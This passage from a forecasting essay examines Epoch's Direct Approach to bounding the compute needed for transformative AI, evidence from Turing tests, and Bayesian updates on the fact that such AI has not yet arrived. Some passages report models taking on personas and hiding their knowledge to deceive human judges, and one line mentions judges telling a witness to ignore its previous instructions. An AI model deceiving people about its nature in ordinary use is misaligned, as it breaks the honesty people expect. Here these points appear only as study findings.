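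A language model's loss is the average negative log of the probability it assigns to each token of human text, also in nats. Some of this loss is irreducible because people are unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, equals the average evidence per token that the ideal judge gains from human text. Once the model imitates human text closely, the judge gains evidence from the model's own text at nearly the same rate.

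Real judges miss a lot, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a slowdown factor. The wait is then

**tokens needed ≈ slowdown × ln(odds) ÷ reducible loss**

where the odds express how sure the judge wants to be. Halving the reducible loss doubles the wait. (The paper's full formula allows for judges who stop at the wrong answer, which shortens the average wait by about a fifth at 90% confidence.)

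To get a bound on transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu needed two more numbers, and they averaged guesses from Epoch's staff for both. They put the slowdown between 10 and 289 with 70% probability, which implies a median of 53. They put the length over which a transformative model must pass as human between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, with a median of 21,000, the length of a long scientific paper.

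With both medians and a judge who wants 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, the reducible loss has to fall to

**53 × 2.2 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 0.0055 nats per token**

This takes about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, according to the scaling law Barnett and Besiroglu used. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a higher median of 10³⁶ FLOP from running Epoch's code, possibly because the code also adjusts for transformative AI not having arrived yet. Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate highly speculative, and Epoch AI says the interactive version does not represent its authors' overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

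Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, uses nearly the same formula as the Direct Approach. Liu treats peer review as a Turing test for scientists and calculates that scaling up a GPT model until its papers passed would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Liu concludes from this that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. But this conclusion assumes that imitating scientists is necessary for general intelligence, while the argument only shows that it is sufficient.

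### The predicted wait for GPT-4

The scaling law comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla work of 2022:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the irreducible loss. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss. Under this law, the best use of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be to train a model with 160 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. The parameter term would then be 0.063 and the data term 0.076, so the reducible loss would be 0.14 nats per token. At that loss, an ideal judge would need about 21 tokens, or one or two sentences, to reach 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1).

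In 2024, Epoch's researchers tried to reproduce the law. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they read the points off a published chart and fitted the curve again. DeepMind's constants did not match the points and also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. The table applies rounded constants, as listed by Convergence Analysis, to GPT-4's compute.

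| Constants | E | A | B | α | β | Reducible loss | Tokens to reach 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 21 |
| Epoch's correction | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 39 |
| The same, with five outlying points | 1.89 | 463 | 12,529 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 51 |

The last row is very uncertain because the standard error of B is about five times B. With the main correction, GPT-4's text is almost twice as hard to detect as the 2022 constants imply.

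The slowdown factor matters much more. The next table uses 90% confidence, as Barnett and Besiroglu do in their main chart. The last two columns give the training compute a model needs to last 21,000 tokens, to the nearest order of magnitude.

| Slowdown | GPT-4's wait, 2022 constants | GPT-4's wait, corrected | Requirement, 2022 constants | Requirement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 16 tokens | 30 tokens | 10⁴⁶ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
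| 10 | 160 | 300 | 10³⁹ | 10³⁶ |
| 53 | 850 | 1,500 | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| 250 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ |

A slowdown five times larger lowers the compute requirement by about four orders of magnitude, because reducible loss falls slowly with compute. Halving that loss takes about 90 times as much compute with the 2022 constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones. A larger slowdown means worse judges, and transformative AI then looks closer because a model doesn't have to imitate humans as well when its judges miss most of the clues.

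Convergence Analysis found the same sensitivity in the interactive model's dates. The model's default range for the slowdown, 6.6 to 433, gave a median of 2033 for transformative AI. The median moved to 2039 with a range of 5 to 100, and to 2076 with a range of 2 to 5. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved the median to 2057.

The extrapolation is also weak because a transformative model needs a reducible loss of about 0.0055, and the standard error of the irreducible loss in Epoch's correction is 0.03, about five times as large. We can't tell from existing training runs whether the curve still holds that close to the irreducible loss.

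### What happened in Turing tests

The largest test was an online game called "Human or Not?" from early 2023. More than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or one of several language models, then guessed which it was. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot.

Two smaller studies tested GPT-4 in the same two-party format. In the first, from 2023, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, against 66% for real people. The second, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), used five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, against 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. When the researchers repeated the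 test on students with GPT-4o, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time, slightly more often than real people (71%).

In Turing's original game, the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and must choose between them. This is harder for the machine than a test with a single conversation, which the judge can compare only with an idea of how people talk. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the original version with 126 students and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes. The median conversation had eight messages, counting both sides.

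Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, so 50% means judges did no better than guessing.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Both groups | Online workers, 15 minutes |
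|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |

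The results for ELIZA show that judges weren't just guessing. Yet they chose GPT-4.5 with a persona far more often than the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, and a machine can fit that idea better than a human can.

For the 15-minute test, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new online workers and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages. They conclude that the models still passed. But the Direct Approach predicts that judges improve with more text, and there is weak evidence that they did. Among online workers, LLaMa's success rate with a persona fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop could be due to chance, and within the 15-minute test, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

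Later tests vary the language, the medium and the person the machine imitates. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a three-party test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed it. *Human or Machine?* (2026) ran a speech version and found that human judges had an accuracy of about 73% overall and about 84% on conversations between a person and a machine.

Wellyanto and colleagues had a language model imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's messages. When friends and colleagues tried to pick out the real author, they chose the author over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, and the model over another friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

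Longer texts give a very different result. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which hired annotators labelled 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. A majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing, but had no special training, was wrong about only one article, even though some of the texts had been paraphrased or "humanised" to avoid detection. These annotators relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features.

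### The slowdown these results imply

Liu used "Human or Not?" to estimate the slowdown factor. Liu puts each side's text at about 30 to 50 tokens and the judges' accuracy at 60% to 70%, which means the judges gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge trying to tell GPT-4 from a human would gain 0.14. The ratio gives a slowdown of 5 to 14, well below Epoch's median of 53.

Liu's method somewhat overstates how much evidence the judges used, because it treats average accuracy as if every judge were equally sure. In fact, evidence fluctuates from token to token, and a judge with very little of it still guesses right more than half the time. If the evidence follows a bell curve, then

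**accuracy = Φ(√(evidence ÷ 2))**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and evidence is the average number of nats in favour of the right answer. In a three-party test, the judge gains evidence from both witnesses, so an ideal judge collects twice as much.

The next table applies this formula to the results, assuming that each witness writes 40 tokens, which is the middle of Liu's range and about the length of four short messages. For the two GPT-4 studies, accuracy is the average of how often judges recognised machines and how often they recognised people. The "Human or Not?" row treats all the bots as GPT-4, although some were other models.

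| Test | Judges' accuracy | Slowdown, 2022 constants | Slowdown, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?" | 68% | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-4, 2023 study | 58% | 65 | 36 |
| GPT-4, Jones and colleagues | 56.5% | 100 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | 36 | 19 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 62% | 55 | 30 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 44% | None fits | None fits |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | None fits | None fits |

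Where a slowdown exists, it is between 7 and 100, so the Epoch staff's guesses look reasonable. These slowdown estimates are rough because they scale with the assumed amount of text. If witnesses wrote 80 tokens instead of 40, every slowdown would double.

The articles lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose each was 1,000 tokens long and its author had GPT-4's reducible loss. With the 2022 constants and a slowdown of 53, one reader would be right 87% of the time, and a majority of five independent readers would be wrong about five times in 300. For the majority to be wrong only once in 300, the slowdown would have to be about 32, or 18 with the corrected constants. Experienced readers may therefore be somewhat better judges than Epoch's median, but much of their advantage over the judges in the chat tests could come from having more text.

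This supports the most basic prediction of the Direct Approach, that longer text makes a machine easier to detect. But it doesn't determine the slowdown precisely enough to be useful. With the corrected constants, the requirement for 21,000 tokens is about 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP if the slowdown is 7, and about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP if it is 56.

### Why a single factor doesn't describe human judges

In the paper's main version, the judge counts every piece of evidence but gives it too little weight, so it would lean towards the same answer as an ideal judge but with less confidence. If forced to guess after 40 tokens of GPT-4's text, both judges would be right 89% to 95% of the time. The players of "Human or Not?" were right 68% of the time, so they can't have differed from an ideal judge only in their confidence.

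Barnett and Besiroglu also offer a second version, in which the judge notices only a fraction of the evidence. They treat the two versions as equivalent because the average update is the same. Unlike the first, the second version allows for wrong guesses, so the table's estimates describe it. A slowdown of 13 means the judge used about one token in 13.

Neither version allows judges to do worse than chance, as they did with GPT-4.5's persona. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that people who knew their slowdown could correct for it by updating faster, and guessed that they also make errors, taking some evidence as pointing the opposite way. Some judges in the three-party test did this when they chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Such errors may also be why ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o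 without a persona, even though its text is much less like a person's. If judges only had a constant slowdown, they would detect ELIZA far more easily than GPT-4o.

Judges' questions also matter, because a judge in a Turing test can look for weaknesses, while the formula's ideal judge only reads. Judges most often made small talk (61% of games) and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but these tactics were rare, and the judges who used them may have been better judges to begin with. A related problem, raised in Sempere's review, is that evidence arrives in sudden jumps if a model's text is nearly perfect except for an occasional obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. The formula assumes that evidence accumulates steadily, so it describes this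 case poorly.

People also differ in how much they know about the writer. The students, who could ask one another about campus life, did better than the online workers. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which models imitating a particular person were far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances. In Jones and Bergen's tests, however, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better judges. Russell and colleagues' annotators may have had an advantage because they used models specifically for writing, or because articles contain more clues than short chats.

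Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown properly. Volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They earn more if they stop early and if their accuracy is close to the confidence they claim. Researchers then compare the number of words the volunteers revealed with the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating this with different models would show whether the slowdown is constant.

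One practical difficulty, according to Liu, is that nobody knows the exact probability that a person would write a given phrase. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since researchers can calculate both models' probabilities exactly. The Finnish test already includes part of the proposed design, because judges choose a respondent and state their confidence after every answer. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses AI judges instead of people, giving them 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute tests. A strong AI judge could show how much evidence people had missed, but existing ones may not be strong enough. In the speech test, nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy, and the best reached 63%.

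### Prompts, post-training and long tasks

GPT-4.5's success rate in the Turing test rose from 36% to 73% when Jones and Bergen added a persona to its prompt. The model's parameters, and therefore its loss on human text, were the same. A chat model's result on a Turing test therefore depends on the prompt at least as much as on the reducible loss.

The formula describes a model trained only to predict human text. Developers then train chat models to be helpful, polite and well organised, which makes their writing less like the average person's. The words that helped Russell and colleagues' annotators identify AI articles probably came largely from this later training. Giving a model a persona reverses some of the change. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says that models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.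 A better test of the Direct Approach would use models that haven't had this later training, or models fine-tuned to imitate the kind of text the judges compare them with.

Chat tests also measure a skill that has little to do with transformative AI. Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when their reason was that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. A model therefore has to hide its knowledge to pass. This is consistent with the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence, but the competence is in holding a short, casual conversation, which most people can do.

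The tests are also very short. Forty tokens is about 1/500 of the 21,000 tokens in Epoch's median, and even the 15-minute conversations contained only around 110 tokens from each witness. Writing a short text rarely requires the things that make research hard, such as keeping an argument consistent or finding out whether an idea works.

It is also unclear whether a law fitted to general text applies to scientific papers. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that loss differs between subjects, and that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model could imitate existing papers well without discovering anything. Sempere similarly doubted the paper's assumption that language has stable statistics, which may not hold for texts that report new discoveries. A judge who checked the results would notice if a paper's findings were false or already known,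 but most readers wouldn't. A large slowdown weakens the whole argument here, because a judge who misses 98% of the evidence may miss the part that shows whether the science is any good.

### What would count against an upper bound

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound of 10³² or 10³⁴ FLOP on the compute needed for transformative AI, so strong performance by smaller models can't refute it. If someone built transformative AI with 10²⁸ FLOP, the bound would still be correct, though not very useful. It would be wrong if a developer trained a language model with more compute than the bound and the model was not transformative. Nobody can do that soon, so in practice researchers can test only the assumptions behind the bound.

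A model that could convince expert judges with its papers but could not do research would refute the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence. If losses on very large training runs levelled off above the curve, the true requirement would be higher than the calculated one. A careful experiment that found a slowdown of 5 for expert readers would raise the bound by about six or seven orders of magnitude compared with a slowdown of 53. None of the Turing tests so far has produced anything close to these results. GPT-4.5's 73% shows that a model can pass as human for a few minutes, which the formula already allows if the slowdown is large enough.

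The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor uses a stricter test. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

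At the pace of the 15-minute tests, a candidate would write about 900 tokens in two hours, or perhaps 1,800 if the judge talks to only one candidate at a time. The next table shows how long models with the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4 should last before a judge is 90% sure. Each cell gives the figure with the 2022 constants, then with the corrected ones.

| Slowdown | GPT-4's compute | Grok 4's compute |
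|---|---|---|
| 20 | 320 or 580 tokens | 520 or 1,000 tokens |
| 53 | 850 or 1,500 tokens | 1,400 or 2,700 tokens |

Judges with a slowdown of 20 would probably catch either model within two hours, while judges with a slowdown of 53 might not catch Grok 4. The bet's outcome would therefore help estimate the slowdown, especially if the judges were experienced and tried to trip the computer up. A persona could still help the computer, but the computer would have to keep its life story and opinions consistent for two hours.

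A model that only just lasted 1,800 tokens would still be far from Epoch's median of 21,000. To reach the median under the formula, the model's reducible loss would have to fall by another factor of 12, which would take about six or seven orders of magnitude more compute. By this method, Kurzweil could win the bet with a model trained on less than a millionth of the compute in the upper bound for transformative AI.

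## Updating on the fact that current models are not yet transformative

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed to train a transformative model. Current models are not yet transformative, so the training runs so far were probably too small, and their size gives a rough lower bound.

### Cotra's cut in 2020

Cotra ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP on a sliding scale. The scale was linear in the logarithm of the requirement, so 10²⁴ FLOP kept a quarter of its original probability, 10²⁵ half and 10²⁶ three-quarters. She then renormalised each hypothesis so that its remaining probabilities added up to 100%.

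Renormalising hides how much probability a hypothesis has lost. On a chart, a distribution renormalised without its low end looks narrower and taller, as if the hypothesis had become more certain. Cotra therefore accounted for the losses again when she weighted the hypotheses against each other. She described the lifetime hypothesis's loss of about 30% as almost a factor of two, but it is a factor of about 1.4.

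She also discounted compute requirements larger than any training run so far, based on a version of the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent $30 million to $1 billion. If that much money could buy a transformative model, AI companies and their research inputs would be radically mispriced, and somebody would probably have noticed.

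Cotra also expected some warning. If the compute requirement were very low, the value AI adds each year would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and world growth would go from 3% to 30% without passing through the rates in between. She thought AI would already be adding much more value if the lifetime hypothesis were right, though she doesn't believe that markets are always efficient or that progress is always continuous.

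### The same cut today

Her requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so the new cutoff has to be in effective compute. If algorithms have improved 3x a year, Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so requirements below that get zero probability.

It is less clear how far the sliding scale should extend above that point. In 2020 it covered four orders of magnitude, from about $1 million to $10 billion at that year's prices. Four orders of magnitude above Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million is about $5 trillion, and no company can raise that much for a training run. The market argument now covers perhaps one order of magnitude, up to about $5 billion. Developers have already trained models at most of the other costs in the 2020 range.

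The table compares the two versions. The last two columns are approximate because they treat each distribution as a bell curve, wide enough to roughly reproduce the losses of 2020, and assume that the genome hypothesis is as uncertain as the three horizon hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Lost in 2020 | Lost with zero below 10²⁹, sliding to 10³³ | Lost with zero below 10²⁹, sliding to 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
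| Lifetime | 30% | 75% | 67% |
| Short horizon | 10% | 50% | 37% |
| Genome | Under 5% | 30% | 19% |
| Medium horizon | Under 5% | 23% | 13% |
| Long horizon | Under 5% | 7% | 3% |

The evolution hypothesis, with a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP, loses little in either version.

Large losses to individual hypotheses change the overall forecast less than one might expect. With the shorter scale, the lifetime hypothesis falls from 5% of the total weight to about 3%, and the short-horizon hypothesis from 20% to 16%. The medium-horizon hypothesis stays at about 31%, because its loss is close to the average. These figures count only losses beyond those of 2020, which Cotra's weights already include. Effective compute has grown by about six orders of magnitude since AlphaStar, but the absence of transformative AI removes only about a seventh of the remaining probability, because most of it was always assigned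 to higher compute requirements.

### The general rule

Cotra's cut is a special case of Bayes' rule:

**posterior probability of a requirement ∝ prior probability × chance of non-arrival given that requirement**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In her version, the chance of non-arrival rises from 0 to 1 along the sliding scale.

The rule's effect is easier to see with a simpler prior. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the requirement is normally distributed with mean 33 and standard deviation 4. The median requirement is then 10³³ FLOP, and the true requirement has about a two-thirds chance of being between 10²⁹ and 10³⁷ FLOP. Suppose also that developers have tried 10²⁹ effective FLOP, and that everyone would have noticed if this had been enough.

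1. The point 10²⁹ is one standard deviation below the mean, so 16% of the probability lies below it. The rule removes all of this.
2. The other 84% keeps its shape and is divided by 0.84.
3. The new median has half of the remaining probability above it, or 42% of the original. That point is 10^33.8, about 6 × 10³³ FLOP.
4. The range from 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ held 6.8% of the original probability and now holds 8.1%. This is the chance that one further order of magnitude will be enough.

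The fact that current models are not yet transformative therefore raises the estimated compute requirement by a factor of about six. However, developers have also come much closer to meeting it. In 2020, GPT-3's training compute was 9.5 orders of magnitude below this prior's median. The gap is now 4.8 orders of magnitude, even though the median has risen.

The chance of success per order of magnitude also keeps rising. If 10³⁰ FLOP is not enough either, the next order of magnitude has an 11% chance of being enough, and if everything up to 10³³ fails, the next has a 20% chance. Each failure brings developers closer to the middle of the bell curve, where the requirement is most likely to be.

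### A prior without a peak

This last result depends on the shape of the prior. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, uses one that has no peak. He treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money. If the chance on the first trial is 1/X, then under his preferred settings

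**chance on the next trial = 1 ÷ (X + number of failures so far)**

If a trial is one calendar year, counting from 1956, and X is 300, the 64 failures by 2020 lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI within the next 16 years falls from 5.1% in 1956 to 4.2% in 2020. Failure was likely in those 64 years anyway, so it is weak evidence about the future. Davidson concludes that, without other evidence, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

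He also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, so each order of magnitude contains 231 trials. His central settings imply a chance of about 2.2% for the first order of magnitude beyond GPT-3. Grok 4 used about 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which adds about 740 failures and lowers the chance for the next order of magnitude to 2.0%. These trials count only raw compute, but including algorithmic improvements would add trials without changing the pattern.

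With the bell curve, failure at one scale makes success at the next more likely, while in Davidson's model it makes success slightly less likely. The bell curve is the better choice for someone who thinks the brain or the scaling of language models indicates roughly how much compute is required. Someone who finds all the anchors unconvincing has little reason to expect success around 10³³ FLOP in particular.

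### Why capability evidence pulls the other way

We can't distinguish between compute requirements that developers have not reached just from the fact that transformative AI has not arrived. Training with 10²⁹ FLOP would not produce transformative AI whether the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP or 10⁴⁰, so the rule scales up the probability of both by the same factor. The capabilities of today's models might distinguish between them. If 10³⁰ FLOP is enough, we might expect models trained with 10²⁹ to be useful for much of the work that a transformative system would do. We have less reason to expect this if the requirement is 10⁴⁰.

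Suppose the observed capabilities are three times as likely if the requirement is between 10²⁹ and 10³² FLOP as if it is higher. After the cut, the lower range held 29% of the probability. Multiplying that by three and renormalising raises it to 55%, so the median falls inside the range, at about 10^31.8 FLOP. This is two orders of magnitude below the median after the cut, and also below the original median.

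| How many times likelier the evidence is if the requirement is between 10²⁹ and 10³² | Median requirement (FLOP) | Chance that the next order of magnitude is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^34.4 | 5% |
| 1 (no information) | 10^33.8 | 8% |
| 1.65 | 10^33.0 | 11% |
| 3 | 10^31.8 | 15% |
| 10 | 10^31.0 | 22% |

A ratio of 1.65 is enough to cancel the effect of non-arrival on the median. The same model can provide evidence in both directions. If a model does programming tasks lasting many hours but doesn't transform the economy, its training compute was insufficient, though perhaps only by a small amount.

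The ratio is hard to choose because nobody has measured it, and people who disagree about the anchors will disagree about it too. Someone who favours the long-horizon hypothesis would not be surprised by success at tasks lasting hours, so their ratio may be close to 1. Someone who thinks such tasks use most of the skills that matter might choose 10.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Benchmark scores, METR time horizons and the usefulness of coding assistants all improved together, partly because developers trained models on programming and mathematics. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, treating them as independent would give a combined ratio of 27. They are far from independent, so a combined ratio of 3 may be reasonable.

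### Whether AI is transformative yet

The calculations so far assume that transformative AI has not arrived. This is easy to check under Cotra's definition, because growth of 30% a year would add about $30 trillion to a world economy of around $100 trillion in one year, compared with $3 trillion at the usual 3%. Actual growth is nowhere near 30%, and no plausible error in the statistics could hide the difference.

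Employment is a worse test of whether AI is transformative, because the employment rate can stay normal despite a great deal of automation. Cotra notes that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, mainly farming, with little or no lasting effect on the share of people who can find jobs. Falling employment in a few occupations would show that AI was replacing some workers, but not that it was transforming the economy.

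Partial automation could be more informative than either measure. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that AI at the time could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The AI market was worth $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% of tasks should add about $500 billion a year to world output. He expected AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to be worth around $10 trillion a year if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

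His best guess for the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude. With that gap, if full automation required 10³¹ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁷ could automate 20% of tasks. At the central rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's effective training compute is well above 10²⁷ FLOP. If we knew that current models fell short of 20%, the requirement would have to be above 10³³ FLOP, which would remove half of the example's prior and raise its median to 10^35.7.

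A gap of one order of magnitude would rule out only requirements below 10³⁰ FLOP, and the median would be 10^34.2. The argument is much less certain than these precise figures make it look, because Davidson considers gaps from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible and nobody can measure the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. But it points in the opposite direction from the capability evidence, and anyone who counts impressive programming results as evidence should also count the fact that AI has not yet generated trillions of dollars.

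Davidson applied a similar test in his simulations, discarding any set of parameters under which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. He redrew every parameter except the compute requirement, because its distribution came from Cotra, who had already adjusted it for the fact that transformative AI had not arrived. Redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice. The adjustment therefore changed the gap instead, lowering its median from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

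AI research is a good place to look for early signs. Davidson expects shorter delays there and in chip production than in most of the economy, because such work involves fewer regulations and no customers who distrust AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a median forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates. Its model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of the model's simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

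Alexander likewise writes in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective that AI has barely begun to speed up its own development. Both sources offer judgements rather than measurements of current research speed. These judgements will soon be out of date, because developers' effective compute grows about fivefold in eight months at the rate Alexander reports.

A modest acceleration would be hard to detect anyway. In Davidson's model, if AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, output immediately rises to somewhere between

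**1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³**

times its previous level. The lower value comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, and the upper one from having practically unlimited AI workers for the automated ones. Automating 5% of research tasks would raise research output by 5% to 17%, and automating 20% would raise it by 25% to 95%. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than 17%, so they could not reveal the smaller effect. Even the larger effect would fall far short of transforming the economy, so a company can truthfully report that AI speeds up its research without contradicting the premise of non-arrival.

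### Slow deployment and poor elicitation

An existing model could be capable of transforming the economy even though growth figures don't yet show it, because deployment takes time. Davidson expects AI's impact to lag behind its capabilities at least until AI is well beyond human level. So even for some requirements that developers have already met, there is a chance that the transformation would not have arrived yet.

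Poor elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best performance, has the same effect. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks more run-time compute could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. A model that isn't transformative in ordinary use might therefore come much closer to being so if a developer used far more compute to run it.

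Researchers also need time to learn how to use a larger training budget. Davidson defines the requirement as the compute that would be enough if experts had about two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. Developers have had at least two years with GPT-4's level of compute, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but not yet with Grok 4's.

We can allow for this by placing the sliding scale below the largest run. Suppose requirements below GPT-4's 4 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP are ruled out, and above that, the chance that transformative AI would not have arrived yet rises steadily with the requirement until it reaches 1 at 10²⁹. In the worked example, this removes 10% of the prior instead of 16%, and the median rises to 10^33.5 instead of 10^33.8. It also leaves about a 7% chance that developers have already used enough compute for transformative AI but have not yet found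 the right way to train or use the model. A sharp cut at 10²⁹ sets that chance to zero, which is too confident.

### Raw and effective compute

The result also depends on how much compute we think developers have tried. The next table applies a sharp cut to the same prior, using Grok 4's training compute under different assumptions about algorithmic progress.

| Compute counted as tried | FLOP | Prior removed | New median (FLOP) | Chance for the next order of magnitude |
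|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6% | 10^33.3 | 4% |
| Converted at 1.3x a year | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8% | 10^33.4 | 5% |
| Converted at 3x a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 16% | 10^33.8 | 8% |
| Converted at 6x a year | 4 × 10³⁰ | 27% | 10^34.4 | 12% |

The first row shows the easy mistake of comparing raw compute from 2025 with a requirement that assumes the algorithms of 2020, which understates how much developers have tried. We could instead keep the raw figure and lower the requirement. Cotra points out that her distributions for later years would put more probability on small amounts of compute, possibly even below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP. Adjusting the compute figure gives the same answer as adjusting the requirement if both use the same rate of algorithmic progress, but adjusting both counts that progress twice.

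If algorithmic progress is faster, the absence of transformative AI so far is stronger evidence that the compute requirement is high, because developers have already tried more effective compute without success. Faster progress still brings transformative AI closer overall. In this example, going from 3x to 6x a year raises the median requirement by 0.6 orders of magnitude, but it raises Grok 4's effective compute by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

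## How modelers revised their parameters and dates

Forecasters have revised several of these models since 2020, and almost every new date is earlier. A revision is evidence against the original forecast only if new observations caused it. Forecasters also move their dates when they redefine the target, correct an error or change their minds about an argument, and Cotra's first revision includes all of these.

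### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 forecast had given only 15% by 2036. She measured the change by comparing the odds:

**(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3**

This implies that what she had seen and worked out in two years was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it arrives later. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance.

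| Reason for an earlier date | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Lower bar |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Follows from the lower bar |
| Simply scaling up language models deserves its own weight | New hypothesis |
| Investment and AI itself will speed up research | Better model of the inputs |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Observation |
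| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Observation |
| A dollar bought more compute in 2020 than she had assumed | Corrected data |

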